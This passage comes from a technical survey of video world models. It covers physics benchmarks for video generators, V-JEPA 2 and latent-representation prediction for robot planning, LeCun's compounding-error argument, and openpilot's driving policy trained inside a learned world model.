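A study of a much larger model gives a more favourable impression. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Google DeepMind's Veo 3 on tasks it had not been trained for. They gave it a picture and a written instruction, and it generated an eight-second video. They analysed 18,384 videos, covering 62 tasks that they judged by eye and seven that they measured. The tasks included outlining objects, removing backgrounds, showing what floats or burns, using tools and finding a way through a maze.

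Veo 3 made twelve attempts at each of the 62 tasks judged by eye, and the success rate is the share of attempts that the researchers considered correct. They treat any rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability and a rate near 1 as a sign that it is reliable. This is a generous definition of ability, since one success in twelve attempts is enough.

With ten attempts per item, Veo 3 scored 0.77 at detecting edges, against 0.90 for the best specialised system. It scored 0.74 at separating the objects in simple pictures, about the same as Google's image editor Nano Banana. It solved 78% of mazes on a 5 by 5 grid, while its predecessor Veo 2 solved 14%. However, a maze counts as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds. If all the mazes were equally hard, a 14% success rate per attempt would be enough to reach 78%, because 1 − 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 0.78.

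Some of the ability may also come from outside the video model. Veo's interface uses a language model to rewrite the instructions, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. However, they found that a language model on its own, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture. Scores also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When the task was to complete a symmetrical pattern, the best and worst prompts differed by 40 points for familiar shapes and 64 for random ones.

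The mazes are good evidence against simple recall, because a correct path has to fit the particular walls in the picture. The physics results are weaker evidence, because the researchers judged buoyancy, air resistance and similar effects only by eye, and the web-scale training videos probably included many floating and falling objects. Kang and colleagues trained their models from scratch to avoid this uncertainty about the training data. A correct result may also come from the prompt. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that if a prompt mentions a falling apple, the apple may fall because of the text and not because the model has captured the dynamics.

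The two studies are compatible. Training on internet video exposes a model to far more situations, and Kang and colleagues found that scale helps when a new scene recombines familiar parts. Such a model could succeed at a wide range of tasks and still fail when a quantity falls outside its training range.

### How to score a video for physics

Physics-IQ, a widely used benchmark, compares generated videos with recordings of real experiments instead of relying on judgement by eye. It checks where, when and how much things move. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, object that this measures similarity to a particular video instead of testing a law, and that the score depends on the quality of the recording and on how well the two videos line up. Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski (2026), in *CRONOS*, add that the opening frames rarely determine a single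 outcome. A picture of a falling ball doesn't show how bouncy it is, so a model can generate a physically possible bounce and lose points because the filmed ball bounced higher.

Gao and colleagues instead test relations that should hold in any correct video. A projectile launched at 45 degrees, for example, should rise to a quarter of the distance it travels before landing at the same height, whatever its speed and however strong gravity is. Both lengths can be in pixels because only their ratio matters. For two pendulums with lengths L₁ and L₂, the square of the period T is proportional to the length, so the error and score are:

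e = | (T₁/T₂)² ÷ (L₁/L₂) − 1 |

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e/0.2)

If the first pendulum is four times as long as the second, its swing should take twice as long. If the video shows them swinging in step, the error is |1/4 − 1| = 0.75 and the score is 0.21. A video that shows no effect of length on swing time can therefore still get about a fifth of the maximum score.

The benchmark has 40 tasks, from mechanics and optics to magnetism and surface tension. For each task, eight models each made four videos from the same picture and description, giving 1,280 videos in all. An AI model first gives every video a consistency score C from 0 to 100, based on whether objects persist and the event is clear enough to measure. Measurements of the motion give a physics score P on the same scale. The total score is 0.15C + 0.85P if C is at least 80, and 0.15C otherwise.

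ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 came first with an average of 57.76, followed by MiniMax H3 with 54.89 and NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Super with 42.46. The lowest average was 18.81. The spread between tasks was just as wide:

| Task | What should happen | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected vessels | The water settles at one level | 99.01 | 93.09 |
| Light reflection | The ray leaves at the angle at which it arrived | 96.15 | 0.00 |
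| Free fall | Distance grows with the square of time | 34.54 | 18.03 |
| Collision of equal masses | Total momentum stays the same | 26.06 | 4.97 |
| Melting ice with a stone inside | The water level falls | 15.00 | 0.00 |

Free fall is the most informative of these tests. Every video passed the consistency check, so the objects were steady and easy to track, but the average total score was only 26.61. Consistency contributes 12 to 15 points of that, which implies an average physics score of roughly 14 to 17 out of 100. The models can evidently show something falling without getting the acceleration right. All eight models did well on the vessels of water, which may be because any photograph of such vessels shows the state in which the water comes to rest.

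The overall scores need careful interpretation. On the ten hardest tasks, only 57% of videos passed the consistency check, so many lost most of their points because they didn't show the experiment properly. The measuring program seems sound, since it gave an average score of 97.53 to 480 simple animations made to obey the relevant laws. But when it ranked pairs of generated videos, it agreed with a human rater on only 51.6% of pairs, counting ties. Two human raters agreed with each other on 56.6%, so the program is not much worse than a person, but human judgement is an unreliable standard here. The exam also didn't include Google's Gemini Omni family, which led the user rankings in December 2026.

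### Plausible and causally correct predictions

A video of falling dominoes can look right even if the model hasn't learned what makes each one fall. One test is to remove a domino from the middle of the row. The chain should then stop at the gap, and everything before the gap should happen as it did originally. This test is close to Wang and colleagues' second requirement for a world model, that its predictions change correctly when the action changes.

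CRONOS, a benchmark by Begiristain and colleagues, uses photorealistic simulated scenes in which an object rolls off an edge, hits another object, or disappears behind something and comes out again. The researchers vary the camera angle, the surroundings, the kind of object or its appearance, one at a time. To avoid the flaw of a single reference, they simulate three physically possible versions of each scene and compare a generated video with the closest one. To succeed, a video must pass every test, including those for a stable background, realistic motion and objects that keep their shape.

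MiniMax H3 had the highest success rate, 36%, but success depended on more than physics. When given a short clip, Cosmos 3 Super scored 0.92 out of 1 for physical plausibility, yet only 30% of its videos succeeded. The others often failed because objects changed their appearance. Moving the camera doesn't change the physical event, but it considerably changed the quality of every model's videos. Recolouring an object usually had less effect. Begiristain and colleagues infer that the models' predictions depend on how a scene looks from a particular position. They also compared two sizes of Cosmos 2.5. When given a clip, the version with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 14% of cases and the one with 2 billion in 23%, but a single pair of models is weak evidence about the effect of scale.

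Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, tested longer chains of events. Their benchmark has 50 simulated scenes in which one event sets off the next, and 2,832 altered versions in which one object is removed, moved, resized, or made heavier or lighter. They scored nine models by dividing the area where both the generated video and the simulation show movement by the area where either does, so a perfect match scores 1. The average was 0.194 when timing did not count, and 0.043 when the movement also had to happen at the right moment. Describing the whole chain of events in the prompt raised the second figure only to 0.067, but it raised a separate score, based on questions about which events occurred, from 0.193 to 0.325.

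The researchers used 225 pairs of original and altered scenes to check whether the right movements appeared or vanished and whether unaffected movements stayed the same. All nine models did poorly on both. Some pairs of videos were almost identical even though the change to the scene should have had a large effect.

Like Physics-IQ, these overlap scores have the weakness of comparing each video with a single simulated run. In a long chain, a slight difference at the start can send every later object somewhere else. Stretching and shifting the videos in time to improve the match raised the score only from 0.067 to 0.104, so timing explains only part of the gap. Li, Xu and colleagues also looked for the first mistake in 90 videos. In 84% of them, the scene became inconsistent or an expected event failed to happen before the video could be judged on whether one event led correctly to the next.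 The benchmark is therefore strong evidence that the models are unreliable, but weaker evidence about how well they model cause and effect.

In *Dreaming in Distribution*, Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) collected 1,487 clips of real mishaps, such as a child stumbling on a pavement, and cut each one at the moment when the accident had become unavoidable. When the prompt gave no hint of the accident, video models tended to return the scene to an ordinary activity. When the prompt described what was about to go wrong, the videos came closer to what really happened. So the models can generate an accident to some extent, but they don't reliably infer it from the visible signs. The return to ordinary activity resembles the drift toward familiar speeds in Kang and colleagues' experiment, and it would be a serious fault in a model meant to warn a robot or a car of danger.

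### Learning how a lamp swings

*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that, despite these failures, video prediction can teach physical laws, at least for one kind of motion. Li, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned six pretrained video models on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The models received the ceiling's movement and had to generate the lamp's. The only loss was flow matching, with no term for any physical law.

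The researchers then looked for three effects of increasing subtlety. The lamp should swing most strongly when the ceiling shakes at its natural frequency. It should move along an arc, rising at both ends of its swing. And a wide swing should take slightly longer than a narrow one, according to

T ≈ T₀ × (1 + θ²/16)

where T₀ is the period of a very small swing and θ is the largest angle, in radians. With smaller terms included, a swing of 60 degrees takes 7.1% longer than one of 10 degrees. In the training videos, the nonlinear part of the motion behind this effect accounted for only 0.74% of the lamp's squared displacement. All six models reproduced the resonance, and five reproduced all three effects when they were given two seconds of true motion to start from.

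Two checks make copying an unlikely explanation. In one, the researchers replaced the opening two seconds with an artificial swing whose period did not depend on its width. The models still produced longer periods for wider swings. The other check included lamps with effective lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, outside the training range of 0.81 to 1.51 metres. Three models always produced swings that matched a length below the range for the shorter lamp and above it for the longer one. For one of them, Wan 2.2, the typical error was at most 6.3%. The nearest training lengths were 14 to 17% away, so copying the nearest lamp would have produced a much larger error.

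This seems to contradict Kang and colleagues, but the experiments differ in two important ways. The lamps were at most 17% longer than any in training, whereas Kang's fastest balls were 50% faster. The successful models had also been pretrained on large amounts of ordinary video. Li, Wang and colleagues trained two other models without that pretraining. These fitted familiar lamps more closely than Wan did but extrapolated to new lengths in only 14 to 18 of 36 cases, while Wan did so in all 36. The two models without pretraining also merged the lamps into one when a scene contained three.

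So pretraining on video helped the models generalize, but it wasn't enough by itself. Before fine-tuning, none of the six produced a normal swing in any of 60 tests. These results support the claim that sequence prediction is enough as pretraining. They also lend some support to the stronger claim that no other training signal is needed, since the fine-tuning used a prediction loss on recordings too. But those recordings were made for the purpose and showed one simple system.

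Given a single picture of a lamp held at 60 degrees, only Wan of the models tested usually produced the right kind of swing, and HunyuanVideo 1.5 left the lamp hanging motionless in mid-air. A single frame shows the lamp's position but not its speed, so a model that can predict a swing may still get it wrong by starting from the wrong speed. Most of the benchmarks above also begin from one image, so this problem can affect their results. In CRONOS, giving Cosmos 3 Super five frames instead of one raised its success rate from 19% to 30%.

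The models reproduced sudden impacts less accurately than swinging. In a test with a block rocking on the floor, the block should lose speed each time it lands, but in the generated videos it lost only 31% as much as it should have. Errors also accumulated as the models continued from their own output. Giving them the true previous two seconds at each stage instead removed 61 to 76% of the lamp's horizontal error after the first two seconds.

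### Implications for next-token prediction

The experiments by Kang and colleagues and by Li, Wang and colleagues used only denoising, as do most of the models in the benchmarks. None of these studies trained a next-token model and a denoiser on the same videos, which would compare them directly. The results are therefore evidence about sequence prediction in the broad sense, but they don't show whether a next-token model would fail in the same cases or do any better.

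The failures outside the training range probably aren't specific to denoising. If no recording contains a ball moving at a speed of 6, neither the denoising loss nor cross-entropy directly constrains how the model handles one. Kang and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models, which predict tokens, did arithmetic by imitating similar examples instead of applying a rule.

The order of colour, size, speed and shape could well be different in a model trained with cross-entropy on discrete codes. A denoiser's squared error grows with the distance between the prediction and the target, so attributes that change many pixels may have more influence. Cross-entropy doesn't measure distance between codes, but a tokenizer trained to reconstruct pictures may reintroduce a similar bias. If the amount of visual change does determine what a model copies, that would strengthen the AI researcher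 Yann LeCun's argument for predicting learned representations instead of pixels.

Emu3.5 in its current form would not settle the question, because its keyframes are on average more than 3.2 seconds apart, the length of each of Kang and colleagues' videos.

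## V-JEPA 2: predicting representations instead of pixels

V-JEPA 2, a video model that Meta released in June 2025, also learns by filling in hidden parts of recordings. But for each hidden patch, it predicts a learned representation, which is a list of numbers, instead of the pixels. The design follows a 2022 proposal by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, for a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). LeCun agrees that machines should learn about the world by prediction, but thinks pixels and words are the wrong things to predict. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs.

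### The argument about pixels

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a ball rolling across a lawn. The ball's path is predictable, but the exact position of each blade of grass is not. Grass fills most of the video, and a pixel loss counts each grass pixel as much as each ball pixel. LeCun argues that a model trained this way therefore wastes much of its capacity on detail that no one could predict. A model that predicts representations can ignore that detail.

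A denoiser can still predict pixels when some detail is unpredictable, because it can generate one plausible version of a lawn. The argument for predicting representations instead is therefore about efficiency, and only experiments can settle it. Leaving detail out is also risky, because a robot may later need a detail that the representation omits.

### Does a long output have to go wrong?

LeCun's other argument, which he has made in talks since 2023, concerns models that generate one token after another. If each token has a chance e of leading the answer irretrievably astray, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

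P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.1%, this is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.005% for 10,000. The calculation is the same as for the car that never returns to its lane.

The arithmetic is right, but its assumptions often fail. One is that errors occur independently and at a constant rate. Suppose a model averages one error per 1,000 tokens, but the errors come in bursts of ten because a single misunderstanding spoils a whole passage. Then only about one 1,000-token answer in ten contains a burst, and the other 90% have no errors.

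The formula also rules out recovery. If a model that has gone wrong has a chance r of correcting itself at each step, the chance that it is on track after n steps is

P(on track) = r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

When r is zero, this is LeCun's formula. When r is 5% and e is still 0.1%, the result levels off at 98%, however long the output is. A language model can correct a mistake in its working before it gives a final answer, and a driver can steer back into the lane. But a driver can't undo a crash, so LeCun's formula still fairly describes mistakes that are final.

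Even if the model never recovers from an error, better training can lower e. If e falls to a tenth of its value, an answer of 10,000 tokens is as likely to be correct as one of 1,000 was before. Bachmann and Nagarajan object instead that the argument assumes training has produced an accurate next-token predictor. Their path puzzle shows that training sometimes fails to do this.

The formula doesn't favour representations over tokens either, because a JEPA that predicts several steps ahead also works from its own earlier outputs. Assran and colleagues list the resulting build-up of errors as a limitation of their robot model.

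### How V-JEPA 2 learns from video

Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. The software divides a clip of 16 frames into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and two frames, which makes 2,048 blocks at a resolution of 256 by 256. Each training step then has five parts:

1. The software hides large regions of the clip.
2. An encoder, with 1 billion parameters in the largest version, turns each visible block into a list of 1,408 numbers.
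3. A much smaller network, the predictor, receives these lists and the positions of the hidden blocks. It outputs a list for each hidden block.
4. A second encoder, the target encoder, processes the complete clip and supplies the lists that the predictor should have produced.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the average absolute difference between the two:

loss = average over hidden blocks of | prediction − target |

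The hidden regions extend through the whole length of the clip, so the model can't copy a hidden patch from a neighbouring frame. This also makes pretraining closer to filling in a picture than to forecasting.

The loss has a loophole. If both encoders output the same list for every block of every video, the predictor can match it perfectly and the loss falls to zero, but the lists contain no information. Researchers call this collapse. Pixel prediction avoids it because training cannot change the pixels. In V-JEPA 2, the target encoder does not learn from the loss. Its parameters θ′ follow a moving average of the encoder's parameters θ:

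θ′ ← mθ′ + (1 − m)θ

With m at 0.999, for example, the target encoder moves a thousandth of the way toward the encoder at each step. Training therefore can't reduce the loss by pulling the target directly toward the prediction. This usually works, but as Kuhn, Maes and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeVJEPA*, there is no proof that it prevents collapse.

To test what the encoder had learned, Assran and colleagues froze it and trained a small classifier on its outputs, using labelled examples. V-JEPA 2 recognised 77.3% of actions in Something-Something v2, a collection of clips in which the motion matters more than the objects, compared with 69.7% for the best rival they tested. On ImageNet's still photographs, it scored 85.1%, while SigLIP2, a model trained on captioned images, scored 88.0%. The rivals had different training data, so the differences in score can't be attributed to the training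 objective alone.

### Planning with a robot arm

The pretrained model can fill in missing parts of a video but has no information about a robot's actions. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor of 300 million parameters, called V-JEPA 2-AC (for "action-conditioned"). They trained it on less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a public dataset of people operating a robot arm by remote control. Seven numbers describe the arm in each frame: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. An action is the change in these numbers from one frame to the next, a quarter of a second later.

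Given the frames and actions so far, the predictor outputs the representation of the next frame. One part of its loss uses teacher forcing, where each prediction starts from the real earlier frames, and another makes it predict two steps ahead from its own output. The recordings include failed attempts and have no rewards or success labels. A world model can learn the effects of actions from those failures, whereas a cloned policy might learn to copy them.

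V-JEPA 2-AC does not choose actions by itself. A separate program searches for them, using a picture of the desired result:

1. The encoder turns the goal picture into a representation.
2. The program draws 800 random candidate actions.
3. For each candidate, the predictor outputs the representation that should follow, and the program measures its distance from the goal.
4. The program keeps the best candidates and draws 800 new ones from a distribution fitted to them. It does this for ten rounds.
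5. The robot carries out the resulting action, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again.

The system gets a new picture at each step, so it has a chance to recover from errors, which LeCun's formula leaves out. In one example, the lowest-scoring action had the right direction but only about half the right length, an error that matters little if the arm can move again.

### The robot results

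Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a 2024 policy that they trained further on Droid by behaviour cloning. In the second laboratory, they also compared it with NVIDIA's Cosmos video generator, which they had adapted to predict the effects of actions. The table gives success rates in per cent.

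| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 | 60 | 0 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Carry a cup | 75 | 15 | – | – |
| Carry a box | 75 | 70 | – | – |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80 | 15 | 80 | 0 |
| Pick up and place a box | 65 | 10 | 50 | 0 |

V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose an action, while Cosmos took 4 minutes and evaluated a tenth as many candidates. Each candidate took about 2 milliseconds with V-JEPA 2-AC and 300 milliseconds with Cosmos, a 150-fold difference. This is strong evidence that planning with representations takes less compute.

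The comparison with Cosmos is weaker evidence that representations are a better training target than pixels. Cosmos is not strictly a pixel model, because it denoises compressed codes that a decoder then turns into a picture. It is also much larger than V-JEPA 2-AC, with 7 billion parameters, and it was tested with fewer candidates, which may have lowered its success rate. Latent models are faster, but *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) notes that they produce no picture a person could inspect.

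These results give some support to the claim that prediction is enough as the only training signal. V-JEPA 2-AC learned entirely from recordings and then worked in closed loop in a new place, though only on short tasks and with many failures. But training taught the model only to predict what each action would lead to, so the goal and the search for actions to reach it had to be supplied separately. For picking and placing, people also provided two intermediate pictures, one of the grasp and one of the object near its destination, and the program switched between goals after a fixed number of steps. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked.

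### Comparisons that change only the target

Kosova and Croce (2026) compared the two targets more directly in *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control*. They trained two identical encoders of 4.9 million parameters on videos of a simulated two-legged walker. One learned to reconstruct pixels, and the other to predict hidden representations as V-JEPA does.

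The reconstruction encoder retained more information. A linear model could recover 78% of the variation in the walker's posture and speed from its output, but only 47% from the latent-prediction encoder's. Reconstruction also gave slightly better one-step predictions. But in 47-step rollouts, the error averaged 8.0 times its teacher-forced level with reconstruction and 6.5 times with latent prediction. The latent predictor was also more robust to image noise.

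So latent prediction discarded detail and drifted less, as LeCun's argument implies, but the lost detail included physical facts about the walker. Both models were small, and the test used only one simulated environment. Kosova and Croce cite two other comparisons from 2026. In one, reconstruction gave better pictures but worse planning. In the other, most of the benefit came from training on video at all, and latent prediction added a modest advantage. Neither comparison held the architecture and the rest of the pretraining constant.

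*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) also reports that latent prediction was more robust when observations were unpredictable and planning was difficult. But predicting pixels can help create a good latent target. In *Rethinking JEPA* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Apple trained a target encoder by pixel prediction and then froze it. A second encoder, which learned to predict the frozen encoder's representations, outperformed V-JEPA 2 on video benchmarks. Freezing the target encoder also removes the need for a moving average.

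### Good single steps and bad rollouts

Latent models, too, can give poor rollouts even when their one-step predictions are as good as possible. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (Wang, Cai and Hong, 2026) proves this with small examples. In one, each number is the square of the previous number plus random noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Starting from 0, the best prediction for the next step is 0, and feeding that back in gives 0 again. But the true average after two steps is 1, because the noise from the first step is squared, so its positive and negative values no longer cancel out.

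In another example, a point rotates and the model receives only one of its coordinates. Two models were trained to predict a single step. After 16 steps, the error was 0.778 for the model that received only the latest value and 0.056 for the one that received the last eight. Adding history was enough to reduce the error without changing the loss.

A real robot's world model may need both training on longer predictions and sharper images. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) trained latent world models of 22 million to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. When the models were trained to predict only two steps from their own output, larger ones were not reliably better at reaching around an obstacle in simulation. After a final stage of training with ten-step predictions and sharper images, performance rose steadily with computing power. Both changes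 were made at once, so their separate effects are unknown. This training needs no expert to correct the model, because the recordings already show what followed each action.

### When the same action can have two results

V-JEPA 2-AC outputs a single prediction for each action, so when two results are possible it may predict something in between, like the averaged steering angle that points at the obstacle. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by combining latent prediction with denoising. Its model, S-JEPA, learns to recover the representation of a future frame from a noisy version, given the actions. To evaluate a candidate plan, the planner adds noise to the goal's representation and measures how well the model recovers it given the plan's actions. A small error means the goal is a likely result of those actions, so the planner can use the training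 loss to score plans.

The researchers tested this in a simulated room divided by a wall with two doorways, one of which is blocked, though the picture doesn't show which. The goal lies behind the wall, between the doorways. Heading for a doorway has two possible results, and their average is farther from the goal than the point on the near side of the wall opposite it. A planner that minimizes distance therefore stops at the wall. S-JEPA reached the goal in 86% of cases, compared with 42% when the same model used the ordinary distance. Its advantage disappeared when the same doorway was always open, which is good evidence that uncertainty about which doorway is open explains the difference.

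On a real robot arm, S-JEPA completed 85 of 100 trials when given a picture of the goal, while a model trained on the same data with the V-JEPA 2-AC recipe completed 60. With typed instructions instead of pictures, S-JEPA completed 94. The training objective therefore supplies more of the planner than it did in V-JEPA 2-AC, but a person still sets the goal and a separate program still searches for the actions. *LeWAM* (2026) trains latent prediction together with a flow-matching policy, so one model can both propose actions and evaluate them.

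### Successors at Meta and AMI Labs

*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, March 2026) applies the loss to visible as well as hidden patches, which makes the representation more precise about where things are. This and other changes raised the success rate for grasping with a real robot by 20 percentage points over V-JEPA 2-AC.

RoboJEPA builds on that encoder but trains on 6,692 hours of robot data instead of 62. Its largest model succeeded in 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place trials. The last figure is well below V-JEPA 2-AC's, but RoboJEPA received only a picture of the final result, with no intermediate goals. Zholus and colleagues also ran π0.5, a robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence that takes written instructions, and it scored 5%, 0% and 53% on the same three tasks. They present these figures as context, because the two systems had different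 goals and training. RoboJEPA did better at the simpler movements, grasping and lifting, while π0.5 did better at pick-and-place, the most common task in its training data.

With more computing power, the RoboJEPA models' prediction error fell so regularly that a curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the errors of the two largest. The curve also suggests that the models have learned nearly all they can from their data. In simulation, no model could push an object to a target until training had used about 10²² arithmetic operations.

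AMI Labs has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), but has not announced a product. Michael Rabbat, who worked on V-JEPA 2 and is now the company's vice-president for world models, said in September 2026 that it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

V-JEPA 2 researchers, including LeCun, contributed to LeVJEPA, which Kuhn and colleagues published in August 2026. LeVJEPA has no target encoder or predictor. It trains one encoder to give similar outputs for different crops of the same clip. To prevent collapse, where the encoder gives the same output for every clip, it adds a penalty that keeps the outputs spread out in a bell-shaped distribution. A constant output deviates from that distribution as much as possible, so the penalty provably prevents collapse.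 On the same data, LeVJEPA matched or beat V-JEPA 2 with 5.6 to 20.8 times less computation.

But all the crops cover the same stretch of time, so LeVJEPA learns to recognise a clip from its parts rather than to forecast what comes next. A robot would still need a separate model of how its actions change the scene, which the penalty doesn't train directly. In a small test by Wang, Cai and Hong, making a similar penalty a hundred times stronger hardly changed the error after eight steps.

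## Openpilot and Gigaflow: drivers trained on the results of their own actions

V-JEPA 2-AC used its world model to compare possible actions while the robot was working. A world model can also be used earlier, as a simulator for training a policy before it controls a real machine. comma.ai did this for openpilot, its open-source driver-assistance software, which steers many ordinary cars under the driver's supervision. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of training the same kind of policy. The first was off-policy, using behaviour cloning from recorded human drives. The other two were on-policy, one in a simulator that redraws recorded images from a shifted viewpoint and the other in a learned world model.

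| Test | Off-policy | On-policy, redrawn pictures | On-policy, world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error against recorded drives | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |
| Lane-centring tests passed | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Lane-change tests passed | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The first row is an open-loop score, the average error of the predicted path on 1,500 recordings kept out of training. The other rows are closed-loop tests in MetaDrive, a separate driving simulator, where the car starts slightly off its usual position in the lane. The off-policy model had the lowest error but drove worst, passing 13 of the 44 driving tests. The world-model policy's error was 9% higher, but it passed 43.

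We would expect this from the compounding-error bound, since recordings of people contain few examples of steering back into position. The two on-policy policies differ on only one test, which is too little evidence to rank them.

### A teacher that knows the future

Each policy consists of two networks. The first turns camera images into features. Comma.ai trained it on recordings to predict things like lane lines, the car ahead and the car's own future path, then froze its weights. The second is a small transformer that takes two seconds of these features and outputs a steering curvature and an acceleration. Comma.ai trained only the second network in a simulator.

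The simpler simulator estimates how far away each part of a recorded image is, then redraws the scene from where the policy has moved the car. It works for shifts of up to about four metres. But the other cars repeat their recorded movements whatever the policy does, and the lighting is wrong at night.

The world model generates new pictures instead. It is a denoising transformer that comma.ai trained by flow matching. The version in the main experiments has 500 million parameters and was trained on 400,000 one-minute recordings, about 6,700 hours. It generates the next frame from two seconds of past frames and the car's next position, at five frames a second.

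The world model also receives one second of real video from later in the same drive, and a second output predicts the path from the present to that future. This allows the model to act as a teacher for the policy. Suppose the policy has let the car drift half a metre to the left, and the later video shows the car in the middle of the lane. The predicted path has to steer back, so the teacher demonstrates a recovery that no human driver performed. Goff and colleagues found that without the future frames, the teacher did not steer back from a bad position. The policy never receives these frames, because a real car wouldn't have them.

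Each practice run repeats four steps:

1. The policy chooses an action.
2. A model of the car, with varied steering delays, wind and other disturbances, works out the car's new position.
3. The simulator produces the picture from that position.
4. The teacher outputs the action it would have taken.

Training then adjusts the policy to predict the teacher's actions in the situations the policy itself reached. The loss is still supervised prediction, with no reward for staying in the lane or penalty for leaving it. The situations now come from the policy's own driving rather than a human's, so the correct actions have to come from the teacher.

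The method resembles DAgger, but the expert is a model that learned only from recordings. So prediction losses were enough to teach steering when the policy trained on the results of its own actions, but not when it only predicted the recorded actions in the recorded situations.

### Keeping the simulator honest

To limit drift in the world model's videos, comma.ai added noise to the past frames in 30% of the training examples and labelled them as clean. The model therefore learned to generate a good next frame from flawed ones. Goff and colleagues call this technique essential. Diffusion Forcing works in a similar way, except that its model receives the noise levels. In comma.ai's simulation, a commanded sideways shift of half a metre was still somewhat smaller in the generated video.

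A policy can also learn to exploit a simulator's flaws. In the redrawn pictures, distortions grow as the car moves away from its recorded path. A policy could estimate its position from the distortions instead of the road, which would fail in a real car. Comma.ai therefore added random noise to the features during training, so that they could carry only about 700 bits of information. The limit for one feature is

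capacity = ½ × log₂(1 + S)

where S is the strength (power) of the signal divided by that of the noise. If S is 3, the feature can carry one bit, and it takes 700 such features to reach the limit. That is about as much information as 41 of Emu3.5's picture tokens. The hope is that the network will spend so small an allowance on the road and not on faint traces of the simulator.

Both on-policy versions also worked in real cars. Over about two months, comma.ai collected data from 500 users. On 47,047 trips with the policy trained in the simpler simulator, openpilot steered for 27.6% of the time and 48.1% of the distance. On 40,026 trips with the policy trained in the world model, the figures were 29.9% and 52.5%.

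These figures show that people found both versions usable, but they don't measure safety. Drivers supervised the system and decided when to use it. They apparently used it more at higher speeds, since its share of the distance was larger than its share of the time. No group drove with the off-policy version, so the field data can't confirm the result from MetaDrive. The learned policies controlled only the steering. A classical cruise controller set the speed, using radar and a detector for the car ahead, so the trips provide no evidence that the policies had learned when to brake.

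On-policy training also helps without comma.ai's particular teacher. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (Yadav, Bohn and Meisen, 2026) trained models to predict a car's path over the next six seconds. During on-policy training, the car followed part of a predicted path, and the model then had to predict the rest of the recorded human path from wherever the car had ended up. When the car followed a single six-second prediction, the collision rate on the nuScenes dataset was 3.0% with both ordinary and on-policy training. When the model made a new prediction every half second, the rate was 3.95% with ordinary training and 3.08% with on-policy training.

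Each new plan started from the results of the model's earlier errors, which could offset the benefit of planning more often. Across three datasets, on-policy training reduced collisions by 17 to 35% at the highest planning rate and driving off the road by 10 to 67%. The other cars followed their recorded paths, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could drive among cars that react to it.

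### Copying the last action

More recordings of normal driving may not fix the problem, because a model can predict them well just by repeating the driver's previous action. Suppose a program records ten times a second whether a driver is braking, and the driver brakes five times in a minute. The recorded action changes only ten times in 600 steps, so a model that always repeats the previous action matches the driver 98.3% of the time. But when the model drives, the previous action is its own, so if it starts with the brake off, it never brakes.

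*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes this as a mistake about causes. Its example is a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model that sees the light can use it to predict braking, even though the braking causes the light. The extra information can therefore make the model a worse driver than if the dashboard were covered and it had to learn to brake for the pedestrian in the road.

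To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the observations in several simulated control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, this lowered the prediction error on demonstrations kept out of training, but the policy played worse. They cite a similar result from an earlier experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A model that received the car's recent path predicted human driving better than one that didn't, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 rather than 0.99. But it drove only 54% as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely.

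An intervention would reveal the true cause. If someone switched the dashboard light on by hand, the expert would not start braking. De Haan and colleagues trained a policy that could work with any subset of its inputs, then found the right subset by asking an expert about selected situations or by trying out candidate subsets and measuring the rewards. This took far fewer questions than DAgger. They point out that recordings alone are not enough, in general, to distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies it. A policy that fits the same recordings better therefore won't necessarily drive better.

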